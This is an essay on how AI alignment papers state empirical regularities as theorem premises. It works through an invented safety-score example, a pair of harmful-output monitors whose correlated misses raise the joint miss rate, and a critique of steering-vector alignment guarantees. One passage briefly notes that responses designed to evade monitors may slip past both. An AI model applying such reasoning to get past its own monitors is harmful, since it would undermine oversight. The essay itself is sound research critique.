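# Empirical assumptions presented as theorems in AI alignment research

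## What a theorem in an alignment paper does and does not establish

Most evidence in AI alignment research comes from experiments on particular models, but papers on alignment methods often contain theorems as well. Some of these theorems start from an *empirical regularity*, a pattern that researchers have observed in some models, data and settings but have not proved to hold beyond them. The paper states the pattern as a formal assumption, definition or lemma and derives a conclusion from it. Even if the derivation is correct, the conclusion can be false of real systems, because the pattern may not hold for another model, another kind of request or a longer training run.

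### An invented example

Suppose a team trains three language models to refuse dangerous requests. One setting of the training procedure takes whole-number values, and the team tries everything from 0 to 10. A safety test gives each model a score out of 100. All three models score a little over 40 at setting 0 and gain between two and three points with each step, so they finish somewhere between 60 and 75. The team then writes a paper with three numbered statements:

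- Definition 1: a model is *safe* if it scores at least 90.
- Assumption 1: the score is increasing in the setting.
- Theorem 1: a large enough setting guarantees that the model is safe.

The theorem does not follow from Assumption 1 in this form. A score that goes from 40 to 60, then to 70, 75 and 77.5, with each gain half the size of the one before, keeps increasing but never reaches 80. The team needs the stronger assumption that each step adds at least two points until the score reaches 90, and that the score never drops below 90 afterwards. Every model that starts at 40 or more then reaches 90 within 25 steps, because 25 gains of at least two points add up to at least 50. It stays at 90 or above after that, so it is safe at setting 25 and at every higher setting.

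The repaired proof is correct, but Assumption 1 covers every model and every setting, and the team tested only three models at eleven settings. None of those settings was above 10, so the team has no results for setting 25. If a fourth model levels off at 75, or if heavy training damages one of the original three at setting 14, the model is unsafe even though the proof is correct. The proof adds very little here to what anyone could learn by extending the line on the graph until it crosses 90.

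Definition 1 also contains the empirical claim that a model with a score of 90 on this test is safe in use. That claim can be false even if the score rises exactly as the team expects. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives conditions under which a proxy score keeps rising while the true value levels off or falls.

### Labels, validity and soundness

A *theorem* is a statement with a proof. A *lemma* is formally the same thing, but authors use the word for a minor result that helps to prove a bigger one. (The Greek original meant something taken for granted, which may still fit a lemma in an applied paper that turns out to describe data.) A *corollary* follows from a theorem with little or no further work, as "setting 30 is safe" follows from Theorem 1. A *definition* fixes the meaning of a word and needs no proof, though that meaning may not match what readers take the word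 to mean. An *assumption* is a statement used without proof. A *premise* is anything a theorem depends on, whatever the paper calls it.

Theorem 1 is a *conditional theorem*, meaning that its conclusion holds if its premises hold. The statement "if a whole number is even, half of it is a whole number" has the same form, and it establishes nothing about 7. Mathematicians usually state such conditions openly. For generations they proved results "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an anonymous fact-checking page on plusbeauxjours, puts the number of such results in the hundreds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude. Independent mathematicians then confirmed every step with several proof-checking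 programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The results that depended on the hypothesis no longer need that condition.

Assumption 1 is unlikely ever to be proved, so any theorem that relies on it will probably remain conditional on it. The assumption is a claim about what training does to large neural networks, and nobody has proved anything like it. Measurements on a fourth model could refute it, and measurements on a hundred more could make it credible but would not prove it.

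The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as *valid* if its premises could not be true and its conclusion false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Its example of a valid but unsound argument is that toasters are made of gold and golden objects travel in time, so toasters travel in time. In the invented paper, the argument from a gain of two points per step is valid, unlike the one from a merely increasing score, but whether it is sound depends on models that the team has not trained.

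An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If someone shows that Assumption 1 fails for a fourth model, Theorem 1 no longer shows that setting 25 makes that model safe, but the setting might still do so for a reason the team did not think of. In mathematical logic, "sound" also describes a proof system that never derives anything logically invalid. Computer scientists use this sense when they call a proof checker sound, and such a checker will accept Theorem 1 even if Assumption 1 is false.

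Proof assistants such as Lean are designed to test validity by verifying each step of a formal proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, wrote before the Riemann proof had been checked that experts would still have to confirm that the definitions matched the standard objects and that no crucial assumption had slipped in. For a theorem about language models, researchers must also find out whether the assumptions are true of language models. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a machine-learning paper, answers yes to a checklist question about whether it gives the full set of assumptions and a complete and correct proof, and it describes its assumptions as "empirically falsifiable". This is useful to know, but it means only that an experiment could refute the assumptions, which may still be false.

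### Every case, or the mean of the cases

The repaired Assumption 1 is a *worst-case condition*, one that every case must meet. It requires each model to gain at least two points at each step. An *average-case condition* would require only a mean gain of two points. Suppose the three models gain 4, 3 and −1 points per step. The mean gain is 2, so the average-case condition holds. If all three start at 40, after ten steps they score 80, 70 and 30. Their mean is 60, as the condition implies, but the third model is less safe than it was at the start. The team can prove things about the mean from a premise about the mean. To prove something about each model, it needs more, for instance a limit on how far any single model can differ from the others.

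A theorem can be worst-case over one thing and average-case over another. Gaikwad proves a "finite sample impossibility" for a system that learns from a limited number of human judgments, some of them biased. The result is worst-case over worlds, because any learning method falls short by at least a certain amount in at least one of two hypothetical worlds. But the shortfall is an average over the situations the system meets. The guaranteed minimum shortfall also shrinks towards zero as the number of judgments grows, so the impossibility concerns learning from too little feedback.

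### The methods that the theorems describe

The theorems mostly concern large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses to any given prompt, and much of the mathematics treats the model only as that distribution.

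*Pretraining* sets the model's parameters by training it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code, which gives it most of its knowledge. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. Some versions adjust all the parameters, while others freeze them and train a small number of new ones.

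Developers also train models on human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give scores that agree with these choices, and then train the language model further to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation skips the reinforcement-learning stage and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

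A *steering vector* changes a model's activations, the list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, and leaves its parameters unchanged. Researchers pick a direction in the space of activations and add a multiple of it to them. They often find the direction by averaging the activations on texts that show some behaviour, such as refusal, and subtracting the average on texts that do not. The size of the multiple corresponds to the setting in the invented paper.

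Theorems about these methods often need a measure of how far training has moved a model. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If P(y) is the probability of response y under the new model and Q(y) its probability under the old one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. If P is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and Q is one that lands heads 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08 with natural logarithms. In training on human feedback, developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory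 about language models, cites experiments in which this penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not fix the underlying problem.

The formula averages the logarithm over all responses, weighting each by how often the new model gives it, so a small divergence is compatible with a large change in something rare. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a thousand while everything else keeps its relative frequency. The harmful response is now a thousand times as likely, but the KL divergence is about 0.006, less than a tenth of the figure for the two coins. A theorem that bounds the KL divergence between two models therefore limits their typical difference, and a limit on the worst response requires a separate proof.

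### Why the wording matters for safety

Gan and colleagues explain why theorists look for safety proofs by noting that a test can show that a model fails, but a model that passes may still fail on some other request. Developers have to worry about requests nobody has typed yet, including those from people trying to break the model, and they often have to make decisions about a next model that is larger than any in the published experiments. A theorem with true premises would cover those cases. A theorem that depends on an empirical regularity covers them only if the regularity extends to them, and the experiments behind it come from models and requests that somebody has already tried. The theorem's *scope*, meaning the models, inputs, training procedures and times for which the evidence supports it, can be no wider than the scope of its premises.

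People act on such results, or at least their authors hope so. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says in its ethics statement that alignment research may influence how resources go to reducing the risks of AI, and gives this as a reason to examine the field's assumptions. *Position* (2025), which sets out a formal trilemma for learning from human feedback, advises AI companies to look for better algorithms and not to expect ten or a hundred times more computing power or data to bring proportional gains in both fairness and robustness. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further, calling a "safety-critical AI system", in the traditional engineering sense, a "logical impossibility" and listing limits on what AI systems can do as one option.

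*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) presents a proof that most machine-learning algorithms then in use do not have a "strategic" alignment problem. The paper classes the remaining catastrophes as "agnostic" and counts them as safe. Anyone reassured by the proof is relying on that definition of safety at least as much as on the mathematics, and would also have to check that it still fits the AI agents of 2026.

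The difficulty also arises with premises that do not come from experiments. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no algorithm can certify in advance that a safety property will survive a system's next modification of itself. The theorem defines safety as strict certifiability by an algorithm and assumes that the system may rewrite itself without restriction. It leaves open whether a model that a company runs with fixed parameters will leak a password more than once in a million conversations.

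Papers that cite a theorem can leave out its conditions altogether. In their survey, Gan and colleagues credit Gaikwad with a mathematical proof that strong optimisation, faithful capture of human values and robust generalisation cannot go together. The three-way bound in Gaikwad's paper assumes that, in some definite share of situations, three objectives each require a different action. Whether real objectives conflict like that, and how often, is an empirical question. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more careful in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how evaluations of language models fail. They cite Gaikwad for "adjacent conceptual vocabulary" and present their own alignment trilemma as part of a framework for clarifying hypotheses.

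## Kinds of premise, and how the practice differs from its neighbours

Authors present an empirical assumption as a theorem when their premise is a pattern supported mainly by observation, but they report the conclusion with the confidence due to a proof. The conclusion is no better supported than the premise.

In the invented paper with three models and eleven settings, the team uses a regularity as a premise. Whether it overstates its confidence depends on the write-up, even though the theorem and proof stay the same. The team would overstate its confidence by writing "we prove that a high enough setting makes language models safe" in the abstract. It could avoid this by writing "if other models also gain two points per step, 25 steps are enough", which includes the unproved assumption in the result, as cryptographers routinely do.

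A reader might be 99% sure that the proof is correct and 60% sure that a new model will keep gaining two points per step up to setting 25. If those two judgments are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%, plus any chance that it is true for some other reason. Checking the proof by machine would raise the 59% to 60%. The team would have to train more models to raise it much further.

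### Mistakes, idealisations and overclaims

The first version of Theorem 1 had a mistake in its proof, since a score can increase for ever without reaching 90. Readers can find such a mistake by following the argument closely. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, describes one in a 2009 paper by the economist Robert Lucas. A step in Lucas's proof needs the ratio α/γ to be less than 1, but the same page contains the equation γ = αγ/(γ + δ), in which all three quantities are positive. Rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so the ratio is greater than 1. Finding this mistake requires no data about real economies, whereas showing that an empirical regularity is false does require data.

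An idealisation is a premise that its author knows to be false of real systems, such as a plane without friction. In *Camaleones*, the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2014) distinguishes idealisations that leave something out, such as transaction costs, from deliberate distortions, such as assuming that people live for ever. Declaring an idealisation openly invites readers to ask how large an error it causes. An empirical regularity, by contrast, might be exactly true, and readers need to ask how far it extends.

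Researchers can also overclaim from experiments without any theorem. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, object to a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier had a low error rate only on test images from the same distribution as its training images, while dermatologists work in varied and changing circumstances. A reader who knows how such studies work can ask where the images came from. In the invented paper, the team overgeneralizes in a similar way in Assumption 1, before the proof begins, so a reader who checks only the proof will miss it.

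### Mathiness

Lipton and Steinhardt also made the best-known complaint about decorative mathematics in machine learning. They use *mathiness* for mathematics that obscures or impresses instead of clarifying, and they trace it to mixing up formal and informal claims. Lipton recalls hearing, as a doctoral student, that a paper needed more equations. They wrote the paper for a debate at a machine-learning conference and took several of the examples from their own work. The general complaint is much older. They note that in 1976 Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of abandoning self-discipline.

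Lipton and Steinhardt list *spurious theorems* as a common form of mathiness. Authors include these theorems to lend authority to experimental results, even though the theorems' conclusions do not support the paper's main claims. Steinhardt gives an example from his own work, a 2015 paper with Percy Liang. It discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains", a kind of random process, which had limited relevance to the proposed learning algorithm but may have made the work look theoretically deep.

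Their other example is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. Adam worked very well in experiments. The paper also included a theorem that the method converges when the problem is convex, roughly meaning that the error surface is a single bowl with no separate valleys to get stuck in. Neural networks do not have error surfaces like that, and the paper was mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but even a correct proof would have covered only convex problems.

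Readers can delete a spurious theorem without weakening a paper's main claim, but the invented paper's main claim is the conclusion of Theorem 1. Its mathematics is also clear, so a complaint about mathiness would not identify its flaw, although a paper can have both problems.

Lipton and Steinhardt took the word "mathiness" from Romer, who used it for a style of economic theory that mixes words and symbols but allows slippage between them, and between theoretical and empirical statements. In one of his examples, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott add an input called "location" to a model of production. It has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe, yet they assert without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether another 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as another five-year-old.

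Romer's most mathematical example is about limits. Lucas and Benjamin Moll derive a long-run growth rate γ from an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They then offer an alternative which they call "observationally equivalent": knowledge starts out bounded, but new knowledge arrives at some very low rate β. Any economy of this kind does eventually grow at rate γ. The lower β is, however, the longer this takes, and at any fixed date T the growth rate g falls towards zero as β does. The answer therefore depends on which limit comes first:

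$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \lim_{T\to\infty} g_\beta(T)=\gamma,\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\ \lim_{\beta\to 0} g_\beta(T)=0$$

Anyone measuring growth does so at a particular date, so they would find the two economies quite different. A theorem about what training does "in the limit" leaves the same gap if nobody works out how long training takes to get close to that limit.

Romer also worries that mathiness could discourage good mathematical theory. Readers find it hard to tell the two apart, and after enough disappointments they may stop taking any paper with symbols seriously. Authors would then have little reason to do the hard work that good theory requires.

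### Musgrave's three kinds of assumption, and a fourth

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, sorts assumptions by their function. A *negligibility assumption* states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study. A *domain assumption* states where the theory applies. A *heuristic assumption* simplifies the development of the theory and is usually meant to be relaxed later. *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) sets out Musgrave's example, "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist who writes this may mean that a deficit would make no detectable difference, that the results apply only to balanced budgets, or that the analysis merely starts with balanced budgets.

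An assumption can change kind over time. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another as too small to matter. As astronomers' observations became more precise, this assumption became a first step towards a theory of how planets disturb each other's orbits. That was progress, but Musgrave suspected that theorists also make such changes to escape criticism, turning a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one. Readers who do not distinguish the kinds fail to notice the change.

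Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, classifies assumptions by the reasons for making them, so the same assumption can be of different kinds for different people. To measure how far firms' prices exceed their marginal costs, the economist Robert Hall assumed that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random deviations. He thought productivity shocks were not an important source of booms and recessions. Economists who explain booms and recessions by such shocks could accept the assumption only as a convenience, if at all.

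If Musgrave's kinds of assumption are defined by the reasons for making them, assumptions made because experiments showed a pattern could be a further kind, which he did not list. Such an empirical regularity is usually the main basis for the conclusion, as the gain of two points per step is in Theorem 1, while a negligibility assumption lets the author leave a factor out. An assumption can be of both kinds, since an author may have data showing that a factor is negligible.

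### One assumption, read in four ways

Suppose a company runs two automated monitors over everything its model writes, and each monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful responses. The company's researchers assume that the misses are independent, and prove that both monitors miss the same harmful response 1 time in 10,000. If p is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the rate at which both miss is

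$$p^2+\rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

This equals 1 in 10,000 when p is 0.01 and ρ is zero. As a negligibility assumption, independence means that any correlation between the real monitors is too small to matter, so the theorem gives their approximate rate. This is a strong assumption, because even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the rate to about 2 in 10,000.

If independence is a domain assumption, the theorem applies only to pairs of monitors whose misses are independent. Nobody can then dispute the theorem, but it gives no figure for the company's own monitors until someone shows that their misses are independent. The misses of two monitors trained on the same data probably are not independent.

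If independence is a heuristic assumption, the researchers still have to measure ρ and put it into the formula before they have an estimate of the rate. If ρ is 0.1, the rate is about 11 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the researchers assumed independence because they had observed it. They ran both monitors on 20,000 harmful responses and found two that both missed, the number independence predicts. The theorem then supports a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 for these monitors on responses like those in the test. It doesn't support any rate for responses designed to evade monitors, which may well get past both.

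Even for ordinary responses, the evidence is weak. If the true rate of joint misses were 2 in 10,000, a test of this size would still find two or fewer about 24% of the time. In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, Mäki (2000) refines Musgrave's division by separating negligible effects from undetectable ones. The distinction matters here because the test could easily miss a correlation of 0.01, which doubles the rate of joint misses.

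The words "assume that the misses are independent" and the proof both fit all four readings. A critic who measures a correlation of 0.1 may therefore be told that the theorem was only about independent monitors. A critic who then doubts that such monitors exist may be told that independence was a first approximation, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 can stay in the abstract in both cases.

### Where an observation can enter a proof

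An empirical assumption is easiest to notice when it is numbered and labelled as an assumption, because the label prompts readers to ask whether it is true. It can also enter through a definition. Researchers might define two monitors as *complementary* if their misses are independent, and prove that complementary monitors jointly miss 1 response in 10,000. The definition is unobjectionable, but several pages later the researchers make an empirical claim by calling their own monitors complementary. Readers may accept the word because it sounds natural for any two monitors that look for different things. Lipton and Steinhardt call such terms *suggestive definitions*. They point to research on fairness in machine learning, where "fairness" and "discrimination" often refer to simple statistics of a model's predictions, which misleads policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements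 into a system.

Mathematicians write "without loss of generality" when proving a restricted case is enough to prove the general one. The researchers can use the phrase to assume that monitor A has the lower miss rate, because they choose which monitor to call A, but not to assume that all harmful responses are equally hard to spot. Suppose that one harmful response in ten is hard to spot, and that each monitor independently misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each monitor still misses 1 response in 100 overall, but both miss the same response 1 time in 1,000, ten times the rate in the theorem.

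Researchers can also treat a fitted curve as a law. Suppose a monitor misses 4% of harmful responses after training on 1,000 examples, 2% after 10,000 and 1% after 100,000. The researchers assume that the miss rate halves with every tenfold increase in data, and prove that about 210 million examples will bring it down to 0.1%. But a curve that levels off at 0.2% can pass within 0.03 percentage points of all three measurements, and if that curve is correct, no amount of data will bring the miss rate down to 0.1%.

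Finally, an author can cite an experimental paper as if it had proved a lemma. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that neural networks are hard to train because of saddle points, where the error surface curves up in some directions and down in others, rather than local minima. As one piece of evidence, they cited a physics paper by Alan Bray and David Dean for the statement that, on certain random surfaces in high dimensions, all local minima are likely to have an error very close to the lowest possible. Lipton and Steinhardt understand this statement, which looks like a theorem, as partly a numerical finding that the gap between these errors is small for typical parameter values, not as a proof that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. They add that Dauphin and colleagues state and test their broader point about saddle points more clearly.

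A claim can come to be accepted as fact in this way even if nobody has measured the effect it describes. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy attributed the success of batch normalisation, a training technique, to its effect on "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of a network's activations during training. They never specified how to measure the change, and some later work suggests that the explanation may be wrong. Another paper from the same year described the problems caused by this shift as well known.

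### Chameleon models and Friedman's defence

Pfleiderer's essay describes a habit in finance and economics similar to the one in alignment papers. Pfleiderer calls a model a *chameleon* if it rests on assumptions with dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions uncritically to the economy. It usually begins as what Pfleiderer calls a bookshelf model, which only explores what follows from certain assumptions. Other people then cite it in the form "Q shows that X". The essay explains that this should be shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", and Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, picks out that passage as the heart of the essay. When a sceptic questions those assumptions, the model's defenders may reply that it was only a theoretical exercise, or that every model has unrealistic assumptions.

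Pfleiderer also points out that a reasonably skilled theorist can work backwards from a desired result to assumptions that produce it, so we can't infer anything definite about the world from the existence of a model for X. Working backwards can be useful if everyone recognises that the theorist has done this. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller did something similar in 1958, when they identified what has to be true for a firm's capital structure, its mix of debt and equity, to be irrelevant. Their result also shows what could make it relevant.

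Pfleiderer wants economists to filter a model before they use it, by comparing its assumptions with what they already know about the world. A model of asset prices in which nobody is uncertain about any return fails at once. An empirical regularity is harder to catch this way because it agrees with every measurement so far.

The best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay. In passages quoted by Caamaño Alegre, Friedman observes that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Every useful theory leaves nearly everything out. Its assumptions need only be good enough approximations for its purpose, and Friedman held that only the theory's predictions can show whether they are. Economists know that costs matter more to a business than its owner's eye colour because ignoring costs makes their predictions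 worse. Friedman even wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds the essay too ambiguous and inconsistent to contain a single doctrine, but its critics have usually answered the argument above.

Musgrave replies that the slogan is false of all three kinds of assumption. A physicist who calls air resistance negligible assumes that it is too small to matter, which can be true even though there is air. Fewer real cases meet unrealistic domain assumptions, so these make a theory less testable and therefore less significant. Heuristic assumptions are worth making only if they help the theorist get closer to the facts.

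Caamaño Alegre also reports a different objection from the economist Tony Lawson. The premises that all polar bears eat snow and that all snow-eaters are white imply that all polar bears are white. This prediction is correct, but it doesn't support the premises, and it would be unwise to use them to predict the colour of the next animal seen eating snow.

Pfleiderer argues that a sensible reading of Friedman is compatible with the filter. Decisive tests are rare in economics, because they require some cause to vary for reasons unconnected with everything else. If economists gave every model equal standing until such a test was available, they would have to take many bad ones seriously. Quantum mechanics has assumptions that contradict common sense, but its predictions agree with experiment to many decimal places, unlike those of models in finance. By contrast, *Chameleon models in economics*,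 a note from 2023, recommends rigorous testing wherever possible over rejecting models in advance.

Friedman's argument works reasonably well for the two monitors on ordinary traffic. The company can collect more harmful responses, measure how often they get past both monitors, and stop worrying about independence if the rate stays near 1 in 10,000. It cannot do this for attacks nobody has thought of yet, or for a model it has not trained, so in those cases readers have to judge the premises directly.

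## An average treated as a guarantee: theorems about steering vectors

Developers who add a steering vector to a model hope it will work on untested requests, including attacks. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2025) derive a theorem meant to cover such requests. The abstract states that, under the conditions of their framework, "alignment can be guaranteed with steering methods". According to an appendix, a strong enough vector produces an aligned response to any attack, provided that the vector separates good answers from bad ones in the model's final layer. (The same group had earlier derived a theorem that attackers can always undo alignment that relies on prompts.) The proof is short and, apart from an error of a factor of two, correct. But the theorem depends on a worst-case assumption, which is supported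 only by evidence about averages.

### The three assumptions

A language model picks its next *token*, a word or piece of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. Adding 1 to a token's logit makes that token about 2.7 times as probable relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. To get the logit of token i, the model takes the dot product of its final activations and a fixed vector u<sub>i</sub> for that token. Steering at earlier layers changes the final activations by some vector d, so it changes the logit of token i by d · u<sub>i</sub>.

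Wolf and colleagues label answers as good or bad and define a behaviour score B, the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one. It runs from −1 to 1. Their main results concern answers of one token. If r is the steering strength, their first assumption is that the final activations move in proportion to it, at least while r is small:

$$\lVert d\rVert=\lambda\,|r|$$

The second assumption is that, along the direction of d, every good answer lies ahead of every bad answer by more than some margin Δ:

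$$\min_{i\ \text{good},\ j\ \text{bad}}\ \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}\cdot\left(u_i-u_j\right)>\Delta$$

The third assumption is that, for requests unrelated to the behaviour, such as questions about medical genetics, the shifts of the most probable tokens, divided by the length of d, are random draws from a single distribution with variance σ².

The second assumption is a worst-case condition, so it fails if even one bad answer gains relative to one good answer, regardless of what happens to the others.

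### From the margin to the guarantee

Theorem 1 uses the first two assumptions. Steering multiplies the weight of each answer by e raised to the power of its logit shift. Every bad answer's shift is lower than every good answer's by at least Δλr, so the ratio of bad to good probability falls by a factor of at least e<sup>Δλr</sup>. If R is that ratio without steering and B<sub>0</sub> is the unsteered score, then

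$$B(r)\ \ge\ \frac{1-R\,e^{-\Delta\lambda r}}{1+R\,e^{-\Delta\lambda r}}=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\,\Delta\lambda\,r+\operatorname{artanh}B_0\right)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and artanh is its inverse. The bound therefore rises towards 1 as r grows, whatever the unsteered score. For a request with an unsteered score of −0.9 and a Δλ of 0.2, the bound reaches 0.9 when the strength r is about 29.

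Two later results in the appendix leave out the ½, so one of them gives a "sufficient" strength that is half what the proof requires. For answers longer than one token, Wolf and colleagues apply the theorem at every step, so the margin has to hold at all 100 steps of a 100-token response.

The guarantee also needs large strengths, although the first assumption was proposed for small ones. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the strength of steering at one layer grows without limit, a transformer's logits settle at values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. This happens because these models rescale their activations before computing logits, so the logits cannot grow for ever and the length of d must level off. Wolf and colleagues remark that it would be enough for this length to keep increasing with r,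 but it could do so and still level off, just as the score in the first version of the invented Theorem 1 could increase for ever without reaching 80. If the logits are bounded, every bad answer keeps some probability, and no strength brings the score arbitrarily close to 1. Depending on the vector, the score could instead approach 0.99 or a negative value.

### The evidence for the margin

To check the second assumption, Wolf and colleagues used Meta's open model Llama 2 13B and its chat version. For each model, they took three harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection. For each instruction, they plotted the distance between the centre of the good tokens and the centre of the bad tokens as the steering strength increased, and drew a straight line underneath. They acknowledge that this resembles their definition "but with mean instead of min".

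That substitution matters because the worst pair of answers is never further apart than the average pair, and it can be much closer together or in the wrong order even when the centres are far apart.

The choice of tokens also weakens the check. The 40 most probable tokens with steering and the 40 most probable without it were treated as two lists, one good and the other bad. The first list has at least as high a total logit as the second with steering, and no higher a total without it, so its total must gain at least as much from steering. At the strength used to pick the lists, the centres would therefore separate in the expected direction (or not at all) even if the steering vector consisted of random numbers, so only the size of the separation is informative.

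From these plots they estimate Δλ at about 0.1 to 0.3, or 0.1 to 0.4 according to the main text. They also estimate it by measuring the behaviour score at many strengths, averaged over 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements, and finding the Δλ that makes the tanh curve fit. This gives 0.5 to 3, which does not overlap with the first range.

Their explanation is that the direct estimate has to hold over the whole range of strengths, while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range where the separation grows faster. This is plausible, and the mismatch does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound that a model may exceed. But the distance between centres is an upper limit on the margin, so the fitted values are probably not estimates of the margin.

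In the experiment on harmful instructions, the model always chose its most probable token, so its response to any one instruction flips abruptly at some steering strength. According to the appendix, the curve is gradual because it averages over instructions that flip at different strengths. Its steepness therefore depends on how widely those strengths vary across the set of instructions, whereas Δλ in the theorem is defined for a single request. An instruction that never flipped would lower the final average by only 0.02.

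With the directly measured values of Δλ, the theorem requires a strength of about 59 (if Δλ is 0.1) or 20 (if it is 0.3) to raise a score from −0.9 to 0.9. With the fitted values, it requires a strength between 2 and 12. Wolf and colleagues expect the damage to the model's other abilities to become strong at strengths between 1 and 10, so with the directly measured values, a developer would have to go well past that point before the theorem guaranteed a large improvement.

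### An example with three answers

Steering can produce a positive mean separation and still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a model has one good answer with probability 0.5 and two bad answers with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01. Each unit of steering adds 1 to the logit of the good answer, subtracts 1 from that of the common bad answer and adds 1.2 to that of the rare one. The mean shift of the bad answers is 0.1, so the centres move apart by 0.9 per unit, or by 1.96 if the mean is weighted by probability. In the worst pair, however, the rare bad answer's logit gains 0.2 per unit on that of the good answer.

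| Steering strength | Actual behaviour score | Lower bound if 0.9 were the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 20 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 30 | −0.78 | 1.00 |

Steering works well at first because it suppresses the common bad answer. The score peaks at a strength of about 2.8. After that, the rare bad answer gradually becomes more likely than the good one, and by strength 30 the model almost always gives the rare bad answer. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem's second assumption is false here. But a researcher who measured the mean separation and tested strengths up to 3 would find every score above the supposed lower bound and have no reason to expect the reversal.

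Wolf and colleagues do consider misplaced answers of this kind. A "soft margin" theorem in their appendix H allows some bad answers to gain on the good ones, as long as their total probability is less than a fraction δ of the good answers' probability and they gain by no more than M per unit of change in the final activations. The proof then gives

$$B(r)\ \ge\ \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\,\Delta\lambda\,r+\operatorname{artanh}B_0\right)-2\,\delta\,e^{M\lambda r}$$

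In the example, δ is 0.02 and Mλ is 0.2. The subtracted term is 0.04 without steering and 0.30 at strength 10. At that strength, the theorem guarantees a score of at least 0.70, and the actual score is 0.74. Above a strength of about 16, the term exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees a positive score.

This is an improvement, but it removes the most attractive part of the original conclusion. The soft margin implies a largest safe strength, so a developer who responds to a persistent attack by increasing the steering may make things worse. Wolf and colleagues argue that δ can be very small because models give most of their probability to a few tokens. But a small δ only moves the problem to a higher strength, because M is in the exponent. If the rare bad answer in the example were ten times rarer, the score would turn negative at a strength of about 31 instead of 20.

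Something similar happens in real models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, and used another model to judge whether the concept appeared in the output. The concept's frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. But for some layers and concepts, a punctuation mark became the most probable next token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated. The probabilities of most individual tokens they tracked also rose and then fell, as the good answer's does in the example. Their theorem predicts a steady rise for the target concept as a whole, but they derive it for a simplified model in which every token of that concept responds more strongly than every token outside it. This assumption plays the same role as the margin Δ.

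### The fall in helpfulness

Theorem 2 is about the price of steering. If P<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the unsteered model answers an unrelated question correctly, then with steering

$$P(r)\ \le\ \frac{P_0}{P_0+\alpha\,(1-P_0)\left(1+\tfrac12k^2r^2\right)}$$

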